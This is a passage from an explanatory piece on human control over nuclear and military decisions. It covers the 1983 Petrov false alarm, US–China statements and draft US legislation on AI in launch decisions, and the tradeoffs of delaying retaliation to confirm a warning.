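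The delay helped because Petrov could compare the warning with what else he knew, and because the warning looked more likely to be false the longer radar failed to confirm it. Even so, he told the BBC in 2013 that he had never been completely sure the alarm was false.

Nobody can know whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war, though the incident is often described that way. He did not control the missiles. If he had reported an attack, other officers would have checked the warning, and Soviet leaders would have had to decide whether to retaliate. They might have waited for radar evidence. A different duty officer might have reached the same conclusion as Petrov.

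One success does not show how often people correct machines. The air defence operator who shot down Flight PS752 had a chance to wait and fired anyway, and the Vincennes crew rejected correct information from Aegis. Petrov's reasoning from the number of missiles would also have failed against some other false alarms. On 9 November 1979, a training scenario caused American warning screens to show a massive Soviet attack, so the number of missiles would have made the warning more convincing. Officers discovered the error by checking the satellites and radars directly.

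Software could also make that kind of check by withholding the highest level of warning until both satellites and radars detect missiles. The case for having a person check is strongest when the designers did not anticipate the relevant evidence. Petrov's distrust of a new system in 1983 is one example, although too much distrust could have led him to dismiss a real attack.

### Commitments on human control of nuclear weapons

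Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that humans should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement rather than a treaty, and it did not define human control, provide for inspections or bind other nuclear powers. Either country could use AI to detect an attack or recommend a response without clearly violating the statement, as long as a person made the final decision.

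The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025 makes it US policy that the use of AI should not compromise the safeguards on nuclear weapons, the checks that an order comes from the proper authorities, or the requirement for positive human actions when carrying out a president's decision to use the weapons. This is a statement of policy, and it contains no detailed rules for the advice a president receives before deciding.

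The Senate Armed Services Committee's 2026 draft would go further and prohibit using autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought a similar ban in 2023. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee did not include a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

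The danger in the 1983 incident was that people would act on a Soviet computer's false warning. A ban of this kind would not have affected the computer, because it did not decide whether to launch anything. Preventing people from acting on false warnings requires rules about the sensors and software that inform a decision, as well as the decision itself.

The prohibition was not law as of 3 December 2026. According to Greenberg Traurig, the Senate's bill failed a procedural vote by 50 to 46 on 14 July, and staff from both chambers have been negotiating a compromise. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reports that Senate Democrats blocked the bill because of the war with Iran, not its rules on AI. The House passed its own version by 216 to 212 on 22 July.

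Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reports that key lawmakers were increasingly worried that Congress would fail to pass a defence authorisation this year, for the first time in decades. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) report in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* that on 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step towards combining the bill with government funding and said the text had come together in a way that could pass. His remarks do not show whether the compromise keeps the nuclear prohibition. The current bills expire if Congress does not pass one before 3 January 2027.

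### Whether delay prevents war or invites attack

The argument for delay is that an apparent attack may be an accident, a misidentification or a limited act that the other side does not want to escalate. In *Delegating strategic decision-making to machines* (2020), Johnson argues that replacing human critical thinking, empathy, creativity and intuition with AI in strategic decisions would be fundamentally destabilising. This argument applies to decision-support tools as well as weapons.

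Opponents of delay argue that an enemy could plan around it. If a battery always waits five minutes before returning fire, an attacker can try to destroy it within four. A government that requires human approval for too many decisions may also appear unwilling to respond at all. Payne cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control. In the open-ended games Payne simulated, opponents exploited GPT-5.2's restraint. But GPT-5.2 remained restrained as its position worsened, whereas a confirmation rule only delays a response until someone approves it.

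The two arguments depend on different quantities. Let a be the chance that an apparent attack is false, c the chance that waiting reveals the mistake, W the loss from retaliating wrongly, and L the extra loss from waiting if the attack is real. Waiting has the lower expected loss when:

a × c × W > (1 − a) × L

Suppose, with invented numbers, that W is 1,000, L is 50 and c is 0.5. Waiting is then better whenever the chance of a false alarm exceeds about 9%. A better independent sensor that raised c to 0.9 would lower that threshold to about 5%. But if the enemy could destroy most of the force during the delay, L might be 500, and with c back at 0.5 the chance of a false alarm would have to exceed 50% for waiting to be better. A government facing its first such crisis would have little data for estimating the real values.

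Waiting is less risky for a country whose forces can survive an attack. A country with missiles on hidden submarines can wait for an explosion to confirm a warning and still retaliate, whereas one that relies on vulnerable launchers has more reason to act before the incoming missiles land. Conventional forces can similarly reduce the risk of waiting by moving launchers, spreading them out and protecting them with interceptors.

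Some automation can also reduce pressure to act quickly. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that could transmit launch orders after a nuclear attack had killed the country's leaders. Its supporters thought it would let leaders wait instead of launching on an uncertain warning, because retaliation would still be possible if they died. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), officers in a protected bunker would still make the final decision. But the system also created a new way for a mistaken report of an attack to lead to a launch.

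A commander can limit the military disadvantage of waiting for confirmation by requiring it only for acts that would widen the conflict. A ship could then intercept an incoming missile at once, but would need approval to attack the base that launched it. The distinction between defending and widening the conflict is harder to maintain for weapons that intercept a missile near its launch site. In The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*, the Pentagon official Emil Michael describes a planned American interceptor in space that could hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, before the missile releases decoys and several munitions.

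Those 90 seconds would have to cover detection, any human decision and the interceptor's flight. A mistaken interception might not endanger civilians on the ground, but it might destroy a Chinese test missile or satellite launcher, which could look like an attack on China. In peacetime, automatic fire would leave a machine to determine whether a launch was the first shot of a war. It would be easier to justify if the two countries were already at war and China had launched missiles at American targets.
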